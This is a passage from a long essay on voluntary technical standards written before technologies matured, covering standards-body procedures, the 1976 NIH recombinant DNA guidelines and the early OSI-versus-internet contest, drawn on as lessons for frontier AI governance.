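# Voluntary technical standards written before a technology matured: their track record and what it means for frontier AI

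## What voluntary standards are and how to judge whether early ones worked

A voluntary technical standard is a published specification, limit or procedure that no law requires anyone to follow when it first comes out. Paper sizes, screw threads and Wi-Fi all rely on such standards. Engineers write most of them so that different companies' products work together, and some to keep products or experiments from hurting people. Lawyers count them as "soft law", along with codes of conduct and professional guidelines. Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology*, use that term for programmes that create "substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable by the government". They write that such programmes have supplemented older statutes in the United States as each new technology arrived.

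A few standards are anticipatory, meaning they are written before the technology or capability they cover exists or is in wide use. Biologists agreed on containment rules for gene splicing in 1975, when few laboratories could do it. Cryptographers chose replacements for existing encryption before anyone had built a quantum computer able to break it. Standards bodies and AI companies are now trying something similar for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The results of the earlier attempts are some guide to what to expect, though people who have studied them disagree about the lessons.

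### How ISO, IEEE and the IETF write a standard

Standards bodies write standards by agreement among their members. They differ a good deal in who can join and what counts as agreement.

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are countries, and each has one vote. An engineer who wants a say has to go through a national body such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). According to ANSI's *Developing Standards within ISO*, ISO's committees draw experts from industry, consumer associations, universities, non-governmental organisations and governments. ISO shares much of its work with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. The two now have a single rulebook, which ISO (2026) told its members would take effect on 5 October 2026.

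ISO/IEC (2026) set out the steps in that rulebook. A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and at least four or five of them must promise to supply experts. A working group then writes a draft, and the committee comments on it until the chair judges that there is consensus, defined as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". A determined objector has a right to be heard but no veto, and the committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained. The draft then goes to a twelve-week ballot, and usually to a six-week ballot on the final text. Each ballot passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A project that has not reached the final ballot within 36 months is cancelled automatically unless the committee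 obtains a single extension of up to a year.

The same rules make some allowance for young technologies. A committee can study a subject for up to two years before proposing anything. It can publish a Technical Specification while the subject "is still under development", and competing specifications may coexist. When the market need is urgent, the committee can issue a Publicly Available Specification by simple majority. That specification lapses after six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

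Full standards last longer. The first edition of an ISO standard must be reviewed within five years, and after that the committee may confirm it repeatedly, for up to twelve years at a time. The committee may start a revision at any point, but a revision is a new project with new drafts and ballots. Under these rules, a standard proposed in 2027 could appear in 2030 and stand unchanged until 2035. AI Standards Hub, a British site on AI standardisation, gives five years as the usual outer limit for reviews and names AI as a fast-changing field.

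The IEEE, the international institute of electrical and electronics engineers, works through people and companies instead of countries. The *Standards Board Operations Manual* of its Standards Association (IEEE SA) requires open meetings and gives each project four years, with extensions on request. A balloting group votes on each finished draft. Its members belong to interest categories such as producer, user and general interest, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. At least 75% of the group should return a ballot. The sponsoring committee must also watch for dominance by any one interest and report it. The weak point is that individuals choose their own category based on their technical background, although they must disclose their employer. IEEE SA expects a revision of each standard within ten years of approval.

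The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's protocols, has no formal membership, and anyone can join a mailing list and take part in the debate. Working groups decide by "rough consensus" instead of voting. Their chairs gauge it, sometimes by asking people in the room to hum, and then check the result on the list. The IETF publishes its texts as Requests for Comments (RFCs), which are free to read. It never edits an RFC after publication; to change one, it issues a new RFC that replaces the old. A specification starts as a Proposed Standard and reaches the top grade only after independent implementations have worked together and people have used it widely. The process has no general deadline. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, traces this open, informal approach to the academic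 practice of sharing results and contrasts it with the closed, formal procedures of older bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union.

### Before, alongside or after the technology

Mostafa Sherif, a telecommunications engineer, sorted standards by when in a technology's life they are written. Anticipatory standards are written before the products that will depend on them. Participatory standards are developed alongside prototypes, which are used to test each draft. Responsive standards are based on products already being sold. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, was responsive because the IETF started from a protocol that Netscape had already put in its browser.

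Carl Cargill, who managed standards work for several computer companies, catalogued how standards efforts fail. A committee may deadlock, keep adding features until the market has moved on, or finish a standard that nobody cares about. Committees that write standards before a technology matures are especially at risk of the last failure, because customers have not yet shown them what matters.

David Clark of MIT, one of the internet's chief architects, drew the problem of when to write a standard as two humps on a timeline, a picture that Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Computer Networks* made famous. The first hump is the burst of research that follows a discovery, and the second is the wave of investment that follows once companies see money in it. The time to write a standard is in the dip between them. Before then, the people writing it don't understand the subject well enough, and afterwards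 companies have spent heavily on their own designs and will ignore it. Clark called the humps elephants because a standard caught between them gets crushed, and Tanenbaum thought this had happened to ISO's networking protocols. Clark's advice depends on there being a dip, but in frontier AI, research and investment overlap almost entirely, and often the same companies do both.

Clark was thinking of standards that make equipment work together. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a broader version of the difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they cannot yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, habits and other technologies have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Vermeer gives the example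 of the internet's Domain Name System, which translates names into addresses. A different original design might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments, but changing the system now would be a huge undertaking.

Collingridge thought forecasts of social effects were hopeless, and recommended decisions that are easy to reverse and ways to find out quickly if they were wrong. By that test, a standard's expiry date matters about as much as its content. ISO's six-year specification comes fairly close to his advice, while a twelve-year confirmation is far from it.

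### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Many standards stay voluntary for good. Others gain legal force, which can happen without any change to their text.

The simplest way for a voluntary standard to become mandatory is for a legislature or regulator to cite it in a rule, so that everyone subject to the rule must comply with it. American states and cities have done this with the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association writes. If lawmakers cite a dated edition, the old text remains law after engineering practice has changed, but if they cite whatever edition is current, a private committee can in effect amend the law.

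The European Union links standards to law more loosely. The European Commission asks a standards body for a "harmonised standard", and a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching EU law (a "presumption of conformity"). A company may comply some other way, but then it has to show that it has done so.

Funders and buyers can also make a standard binding without new legislation. A research agency can make it a condition of its grants, and a government can refuse to buy products that don't meet it. US federal agencies, for instance, have to use encryption products that meet standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These requirements bind only the laboratories and companies that want the grants or contracts.

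Courts are the remaining route. In a negligence case, the judge or jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what that involves but does not settle the question. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive the weather warnings, although carrying one was not yet general practice. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may lag behind what prudence requires. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that where rules are missing or unclear, oversight tends to fall to the courts, which apply existing law.

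### One history, several verdicts

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for that report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI models. A draft came out in March 2025 and the final version in June. Bommasani and colleagues argue that past technologies count as evidence for AI policy even before anyone has observed much harm from AI, and they rely on three main cases.

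Two of these are about companies that hid what they knew. Tobacco firms' own research confirmed that smoking was dangerous while they paid for public statements stressing doubt. ExxonMobil researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company described such projections as speculative. The authors conclude that governments should use industry's expertise but have outsiders check its claims. They say they do not assume AI companies have the same motives, and several people who commented on the draft thought the comparison unfair to firms that already publish safety policies.

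The third case, the internet, is directly relevant to early standards. The first protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another, so security was a low priority. The paper cites a 1976 article that counted 339 computer-related crimes in 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that got into 5% to 10% of all internet-connected machines within a day. According to the paper, by 2002 the flaws had become part of the architecture and it was too late to fix them. Its cost estimates are hard to reconcile. One sentence puts the cost to the United States at millions of dollars a year, and the next puts consumer losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions at least.

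The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet-policy scholars at Georgia Tech, reviewed the March draft under the heading "Really Bad History". The reviewer first objects to the dates. In 1975 the Internet Protocol was six years from being defined, the Bell telephone monopoly was intact and personal computers did not exist. According to the draft, researchers had found the worm's weaknesses "decades earlier" than 1988, which would mean by 1968, before the internet existed. The 1976 article also blamed operating systems more than networks. The reviewer then asks who would have used the power to regulate. The likely answers are telephone companies protecting their revenue and governments controlling what crossed their borders. The reviewer concludes, "There was no such opportunity", and adds that people can generally anticipate a transformative technology at most three or four years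 ahead.

Much of the review is right, and Bommasani and colleagues kept both "decades earlier" and "missed opportunity" in the final version, although their oldest dated evidence is from twelve years before the worm. But the review understates what could have been done in 1975. Vermeer writes that the internet was arguably born in 1974, when the TCP/IP design was published, and that its early developers worried about privacy and information security almost from the start. A few protocol designers could have made different choices then, though no regulator was in a position to tell them what to choose. An early voluntary standard may therefore have been possible even if early regulation was not.

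The reviewer offers no data for the limit of three or four years. If it is roughly correct, it is a problem for formal standards bodies, because ISO's 36 months and IEEE's four years would use up the whole foreseeable period before the standard appeared.

Vermeer compares four technologies with AI. They are there mainly because influential people had already proposed copying their governance, Sam Altman's suggestion of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency among them. Vermeer sets them side by side on features that affect how well governance works:

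| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering (as of 1975) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer finds that no precedent fully matches AI, and that the best one to follow depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive and reliant on hardware that inspectors can track, nuclear arms control would be the closest guide. If it poses little risk, private, consensus-based bodies like the internet's would be enough. If it is dangerous and cheap, the self-restraint of genetic engineers would be a better guide than the United States' export controls on encryption, which lost its software industry sales and left security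 weaknesses that were still turning up in 2023. Vermeer also thinks a moratorium will fail unless researchers already agree about the risk, and mentions the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which many of its signatories ignored.

Bommasani and colleagues see the early internet as a missed chance, while Vermeer sees it as perhaps the best example of what private-sector leadership can do. They largely agree about the events, but Bommasani and colleagues judge them by security and Vermeer by growth and openness. Each chose a measure of success along with the example.

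### Four questions for every standard

Asking the same things of every standard makes that kind of disagreement easier to see. Four questions cover most of what matters.

**Who adopted it?** Adoption is the share of a standard's intended users who follow it in practice, not the number who endorse it. Endorsements are easy to count but take little effort to give, so laboratory inspections, product tests and measurements of network traffic are better evidence. The size of the industry also matters, since ten signatories who all comply amount to full adoption among ten firms but only 1% among a thousand. Bommasani and colleagues mention a New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which an outsider cannot tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the rule.

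**Whose interests shaped it?** A standard is captured when it is shaped to serve those it is meant to constrain, or one faction of them. Evidence of capture would be a clause that changed between drafts, along with a record of who asked for the change and who gained by it. Having industry people on the committee is not proof, because they are often the only ones who understand the subject. The first American cigarette warning, in 1966, is a clear example from legislation. Companies lobbied for a single mild line and fought a proposal in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. Evidence like this can take decades to surface, and much of it came out only because people sued. By contrast, the IETF once refused a US government request to alter its protocols so that officials could gain lawful access to communications, which is fair evidence that the government, at least, did not control it.

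**Did it go out of date?** A standard is obsolete when its assumptions no longer fit the technology, whether or not it is still in force. One can date this by taking an assumption in the text, such as a size, a speed or a number of days, finding when the technology passed it, and comparing that with the date of the next revision. A committee's decision to confirm a standard is poor evidence that it still fits, since the committee may simply not have had time to rewrite it. A threshold in the EU's AI Act may already be going out of date. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want officials to be able to replace the measure itself as well as the number.

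**Did it become law?** Whether a standard became binding is the easiest of the four to document, because statutes, contracts and judgments carry dates. The useful details are which edition the law refers to and whether anyone has enforced it. The United States required seat belts in new cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt, which was enough time to learn that belts worked. Becoming law doesn't prove that a standard succeeded, since a legislature can adopt a bad or outdated one.

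### The missing comparison

Even four favourable answers would not prove that the standard did any good, because nobody can observe the same world without it. Vermeer recalls that President Kennedy expected fifteen to twenty-five countries to have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, while only ten have ever acquired them. The non-proliferation treaty of 1968 may explain the difference, but Kennedy's forecast may also have been too gloomy, or alliances and expense may have been enough to hold most countries back without the treaty.

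Partial substitutes include comparing countries that adopted a standard with similar ones that did not, and looking for private papers in which people say the rule changed their plans. Anticipatory standards are harder still to judge because obeying them requires no sacrifice at first. Everyone complies with a rule against something nobody can do, so compliance is almost no evidence that the rule works until the capability arrives and someone wants to use it.

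The other limit is that the cases people notice are not a random sample. Vermeer's four were already in the news as models for AI. Some readers of the California draft complained that its cases were mostly policy successes, which doesn't fit tobacco but is a fair concern in general. Recombinant DNA, the internet protocols, embryo research, rooftop solar, nanomaterials, DNA synthesis and post-quantum encryption all left long paper trails. Projects that ISO cancels at 36 months leave no published standard to study, and people don't write histories of standards that worked so well that everyone forgot them, such as California's 7.5-inch limit on the height of a stair. A handful of well-known cases can therefore show the steps by which a standard succeeds or fails, but not how often either happens.

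## Recombinant DNA: the NIH Guidelines of 1976

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually splice a gene into a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which copies the foreign gene each time it divides. Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) did this with bacterial genes in early 1973. By October they and John Morrow, a Stanford graduate student, had done it with frog DNA. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued safety rules for the technique. No company had yet sold anything made with it, and US regulators did not approve the first such drug, human insulin, until 1982.

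### The pause of 1974

Scientists raised safety concerns about recombinant DNA before the technique worked. In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg at Stanford, told a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might spread a cancer gene from person to person. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he postponed the experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz, who had wider doubts about genetic engineering, went on to make the hybrid molecules and then destroyed them without testing whether bacteria would copy them.

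Two years later Boyer described his work with Cohen at a conference in New Hampshire, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, who published a letter in July 1974 with ten other scientists, including Boyer and Cohen. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

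Nobody could enforce the pause, but some people obeyed it even though it disrupted their own work. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama told hundreds of colleagues in a 16-page memorandum that he was stopping plasmid experiments he already had under way. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson became director of NIH in 1975 and issued the Guidelines, so he knew the events well but also had a stake in them.

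### Three and a half days at Asilomar

Berg chose the roughly 150 people who met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists from universities and public institutes, and a few came from companies such as Merck and General Electric. About 90 were from the United States and the rest from a dozen other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore of MIT, who opened the meeting, ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and of military uses.

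Three working groups were assigned to draft proposals. The plasmid group wrote a long, cautious report that sorted experiments into many classes. The animal virus group arrived without a draft and produced two pages, in which all but one member held that the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderate-risk viruses were enough for most experiments. Andrew Lewis of NIH disagreed and wanted to wait for safer carriers of the DNA, and a day later the group moved partway towards his position. Stanley Falkow, who had worked on the plasmid report, complained afterwards that virologists had steered the discussion and that the harshest prohibitions had fallen on people who worked with bacteria.

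Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, made agreement easier by pushing for the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would not matter much. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers frightened the audience by talking about negligence suits and suggesting that the Secretary of Labor might end up in charge of the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, recalled in a report by Connecticut Public (2025) that most participants were more excited about doing the work than worried about its dangers.

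The organisers wrote a statement overnight and put it to the meeting the next morning. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, who protested that he hadn't seen the final wording, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and now wanted the pause lifted without such elaborate restrictions. The day after the conference closed, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

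### Safer rooms and weaker bacteria

The advisory committee, then 14 scientists, spent 1975 turning the statement into detailed rules. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing, which many scientists resented, and issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976. The Guidelines combined two kinds of protection. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by Talbot, an NIH official, describes both level by level.

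| Level | What it meant |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Adds safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | Adds an inward flow of air through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | All work inside airtight cabinets, through glove ports, with further barriers around them |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain, with approved plasmids or viruses |
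| EK2 | K-12 altered so that it is much less likely to survive outside, with laboratory data to show it |
| EK3 | As EK2, with the result confirmed by tests in animals |

The Guidelines required a combination of physical (P) and biological (EK) containment for each permitted experiment, and a weaker bacterium could partly make up for a less secure room. Copying random fragments of primate DNA, for example, required P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. An EK2 strain needed nutrients that only a laboratory would supply, and sunlight or bile would kill it. Curtiss and his colleagues took well over a year to build the first one. A good deal of the permitted work could not start until NIH certified such strains.

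The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including cloning the genes for potent toxins and releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment. For the rest, the researcher assessed the hazard, a biosafety committee at the university checked the arrangements, and NIH ruled on the harder cases. Fredrickson writes that American scientists did not want local committees second-guessing their plans and preferred decisions from NIH's headquarters in Bethesda. They soon found that this meant waiting for permission every time a project changed.

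### Grantees, agencies and companies

The purely voluntary stage didn't last long. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". That was one reason he refused to delay the Guidelines for an environmental impact statement, although federal law arguably required one first. Once the Guidelines were issued, NIH grantees had to comply or risk losing their funding. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, the other main federal funders, adopted the same rules, and the three agencies together paid for most of the research in the country.

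Companies without federal grants did not have to follow the Guidelines. In January 1980 NIH added a section on voluntary compliance, under which a firm could register its experiments, have its bacteria certified and submit its plans for review with some protection for trade secrets. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in April 1976, and the drug maker Eli Lilly sent in proposals. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that most industries had decided to comply, but gives no count of firms or laboratories. NIH could not inspect the companies, so the claim rests on what they chose to disclose.

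The actions of individual firms suggest they took the rules seriously, partly as something to get around. Cloning natural human insulin DNA required a P4 laboratory. Boyer did not want to work in one, so he had chemists build an artificial insulin gene. This gene fell outside the Guidelines because it could carry no unknown fragments of human or viral DNA. Made-to-order DNA later raised its own safety problem of how to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, a founder of Biogen, took his cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British government's biological warfare laboratory.

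Two breaches by university scientists are well documented. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that he thought NIH had cleared, but NIH had not yet certified it. His laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept studying the clones for a time before destroying them. The published paper described the experiment as using a different plasmid. Some people doubted that account because the researchers had finished the work only three weeks after NIH certified the second plasmid. An observer who spent that period in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Yi mentions no penalty beyond the loss of the clones.

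Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles received a heavier penalty. In 1980 he used recombinant DNA without authorisation to try to treat two patients in Israel and Italy for thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. An NIH panel found that he had broken both the Guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. NIH penalised his existing grants and limited his chances of new ones for three years. The sanction worked because Cline depended on NIH money, which a company scientist might not.

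### Why Congress did not act

In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to ensure that everyone followed the Guidelines. The next spring, a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could cover private laboratories. Fredrickson counted 12 bills introduced in Congress in 1977 and 1978, while Talbot counted 16 in 1977 alone. Some would have licensed laboratories, and one approach was to ban the research until someone had assessed the risks. Committees approved Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, and a House bill, H.R. 11192, but neither reached a floor vote.

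Scientists lobbied hard against the proposed laws. In February 1977 NIH invited leading researchers to hear passages from them, including heavy penalties, and Fredrickson says that this and an angry public forum two weeks later ended the researchers' indifference. Cohen was among the active opponents. Supporters of legislation also disagreed about whether a federal law should stop cities and states from setting stricter rules, and neither side would give way. Meanwhile the evidence of danger was getting weaker. A 1980 Senate bill proposed only that companies notify the government of their work, but by then there was too little interest to advance it.

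### Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the towns that followed

Cities had the power that NIH lacked. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge held hearings, and the city council halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT while a review board of residents studied it. The board's members included a nurse, an engineer, a community worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with some additions. The council's ordinance of February 1977 banned P4 work, set up a city biohazards committee and required strict compliance with the Guidelines. Princeton, Amherst, Berkeley and several other places also made the Guidelines mandatory, as did New York State and Maryland.

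These laws applied to companies as well as universities, and some companies avoided places that had them. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly for this reason. But Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that Biogen, choosing a site in 1980, came to prefer Cambridge because the dispute there was settled, while it could not predict what neighbouring towns would do. The firm discovered that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and helped to write the replacement. It accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but refused a full permit review every year. In June 1982 one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president had to answer to city officials and sample the sewers himself.

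Later, banks and landlords asked to see a firm's city approval before they lent money or signed a lease. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, urged towns to adopt ordinances like Cambridge's, and by 2024 ninety communities around Boston had local rules. By then towns had them largely for commercial reasons, since fear of the technique had faded.

### Europe's directives of 1990

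Britain had gone further than the United States early on. Its 1978 regulations, made under workplace-safety law, required laboratories, including private ones, to notify the authorities before beginning genetic manipulation. The European Community recommended in 1982 that its members do something similar, and in April 1990 it adopted two directives that they had to write into national law by October 1991.

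Directive 90/219 covered contained work with genetically modified micro-organisms. It sorted the organisms by hazard and separated small-scale research, typically with cultures of ten litres or less, from larger operations. Users had to assess the risk, notify a national authority before using a site for the first time, and meet containment requirements that rose with the hazard. Directive 90/220 covered release into the environment. Researchers needed written consent for each field trial. Companies needed approval to sell a modified organism, which was valid throughout the Community once other member countries had had a chance to object.

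The containment directive made the basic scheme of the 1970s compulsory in Europe, but it took effect a decade after American officials had exempted most of the same laboratory work. By then, the scientists who devised the scheme had long stopped worrying about most of the experiments.

### The rules loosen

Within six months of the Guidelines' appearance, Fredrickson thought they needed revision. The drafters had taken too little advice from specialists in infectious disease, who knew how hard it is to turn a laboratory strain into an epidemic one. At Asilomar, two British microbiologists had presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but it had little effect on the outcome. In June 1977 a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it a pathogen.

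Experiments also suggested that the risks were low. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the animals. Rowe and Martin had to work in a P4 laboratory, and could begin only after a court refused to block the study. Their experience is a fair example of Fredrickson's later complaint that the rules had made it harder to measure the risks they addressed. Biologists then discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria cannot remove, so a natural animal gene was unlikely to produce its protein in *E. coli* by accident.

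Even so, NIH did not revise the guidelines until December 1978, eighteen months after Falmouth. It had promised frequent revision in the 1976 version but included no procedure for it, so it had to improvise one while dealing with lawsuits, an environmental impact statement and a suspicious Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, Joseph Califano. The proposed revision ran to 136 pages in the *Federal Register*.

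The new version lowered most containment levels, exempted the safest experiments and, more usefully, let anyone propose an amendment. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting where the advisory committee voted on it, and an NIH official made the final decision. The guidelines then changed about every three months, whereas ISO allows five years before the first review of a standard. In July 1981 NIH exempted nearly all work with K-12, the host in about 80% of experiments. That year Baltimore and Allan Campbell, another Asilomar participant, proposed making the remaining rules a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for NIH grantees.

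By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones without a demonstrated injury. The containment rules cannot explain much of this, because there were still no demonstrated injuries after NIH had lifted most of the rules. More likely, the original estimates of risk were too high. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the Guidelines delayed research by two or three years at most, and that this delay was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1975.

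### Out of the laboratory

The guidelines assumed that organisms would stay indoors. The 1976 text prohibited deliberate release, and the 1978 revision allowed NIH to make exceptions. In 1983 NIH approved a proposal by Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, to spray potato plants with bacteria from which they had deleted a gene that helps frost form. Containment levels did not help in judging the proposal, which required estimating whether the bacteria would spread, what they would displace and whether they might affect the weather. The committee had few ecologists.

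Jeremy Rifkin, an activist whose followers had disrupted the 1977 forum in Washington, sued. In May 1984 a federal judge blocked the trial and barred NIH from approving other releases. In 1985 an appeals court lifted the general ban but upheld the order against the Berkeley trial, because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. A congressional subcommittee chaired by Al Gore had found that federal agencies lacked the expertise to evaluate such releases. It also wanted the NIH committee to stop reviewing projects that NIH did not fund.

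In 1986 the White House divided oversight of biotechnology among the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration, using laws they already administered. The EPA had permitted Advanced Genetic Sciences to test a similar frost-preventing bacterium. That year it suspended the permit and fined the firm after learning that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof in Oakland. This was the first time in this history that a federal agency had punished a private company for breaking biotechnology rules, and the agency needed statutory powers to do so. The field trials went ahead in California in 1987.

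### Whose rules were they?

Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts scholar who sat on the Cambridge review board and later wrote a history of the controversy, argued that the scientists kept control by defining the problem narrowly. If the question was only how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory, molecular biologists were the natural people to answer it, and questions about eugenics, weapons or who would profit could wait. The historian Susan Wright made a related argument about the following years, when Congress left private research unregulated. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, likewise sees Asilomar's main legacy as its model of scientists governing themselves, more than any particular rule.

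There is good evidence for the narrowing besides Baltimore's opening remarks. The planners considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but left him out. His group, Science for the People, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field alone, and the conference never formally discussed the letter. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, said he worried that strict recommendations would turn into legislation.

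Berg replied in later essays that applications to human beings were too speculative in 1975 and that safety was the urgent question. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues go further in *Self-Regulation of Science* (2016). They call the Guidelines four decades of successful self-regulation and credit the scientists' willingness to pause and their openness to the press, the public and other disciplines. The pause was unusual, but "self-regulation" leaves out much of what made the arrangement work. Fredrickson imposed the public hearing on reluctant colleagues, the threat of losing grants made people comply, and in 1978 Califano's department insisted on a broader committee of 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to come from fields such as law, ethics and public health.

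The 1976 rules were strict enough to hurt the scientists who wrote them, which counts against their having been self-serving. Baltimore, one of those scientists, was soon complaining that Cambridge's extra restrictions were holding up his cloning. The commercial interests are harder to dismiss. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the letter asking others to hold back. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions. Robert Helling, a co-author who thought he deserved credit as an inventor, asked Cohen about it at Asilomar and got no answer. Most participants seem not to have known about it.

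Hiding this was a serious failure of disclosure, but Yi's account gives no example of anyone softening a clause to help the patent or Genentech. The Guidelines affected the business more than the reverse, since they pushed Boyer towards the synthetic genes that became Genentech's first success. When critics criticised Stanford for the patent, Cohen argued that it would promote safety, because the university would require companies that licensed the method to follow the NIH rules, but Yi finds little evidence that it did.

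Within a decade, the same committee took up the subject that Baltimore had set aside. In 1985 a working group chaired by Walters finished a set of questions for judging proposals to put new genes into patients, and in 1990 NIH researchers gave the first authorised treatment of that kind.

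## Computer networking: ISO's OSI standards and the internet protocols

Network engineers had an even stronger reason than the biologists to agree early, because a computer gains nothing from a communication standard until other computers follow it too, while a laboratory can follow containment rules whatever its neighbours do. In 1977 ISO began the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) project to specify how computers of every make would exchange data. The market for computer communications hardly existed yet. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) puts American revenue from it at $46 million in 1970 and $4.9 billion in 1988. By the mid-1980s leading computer companies and governments on three continents had endorsed OSI. But ten years later the world had settled on the internet's protocols, known as TCP/IP after the two main ones, and the United States had abandoned its rule that federal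 agencies buy OSI products.

### Telephone companies and computer makers

OSI and the internet both grew out of packet switching, which breaks a message into small blocks, sends each one separately and reassembles them at the destination. The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), opened the first packet-switched network, the ARPANET, in 1969. Engineers then disagreed about how much work the network should do. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies preferred "virtual circuits", in which the network sets up a path before any data move, as it does for a phone call. Louis Pouzin, a French engineer, designed "datagrams", which travel independently, with no path set up first.

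The choice affected who would make money. McKenzie (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, a message to a mailing list of internet veterans, recalls that the telephone companies wanted to keep the valuable services inside the network, while the computer makers wanted a cheap, plain network with the value in the machines attached to it. Alex McKenzie worked on the ARPANET's standards and later chaired one of ISO's OSI groups.

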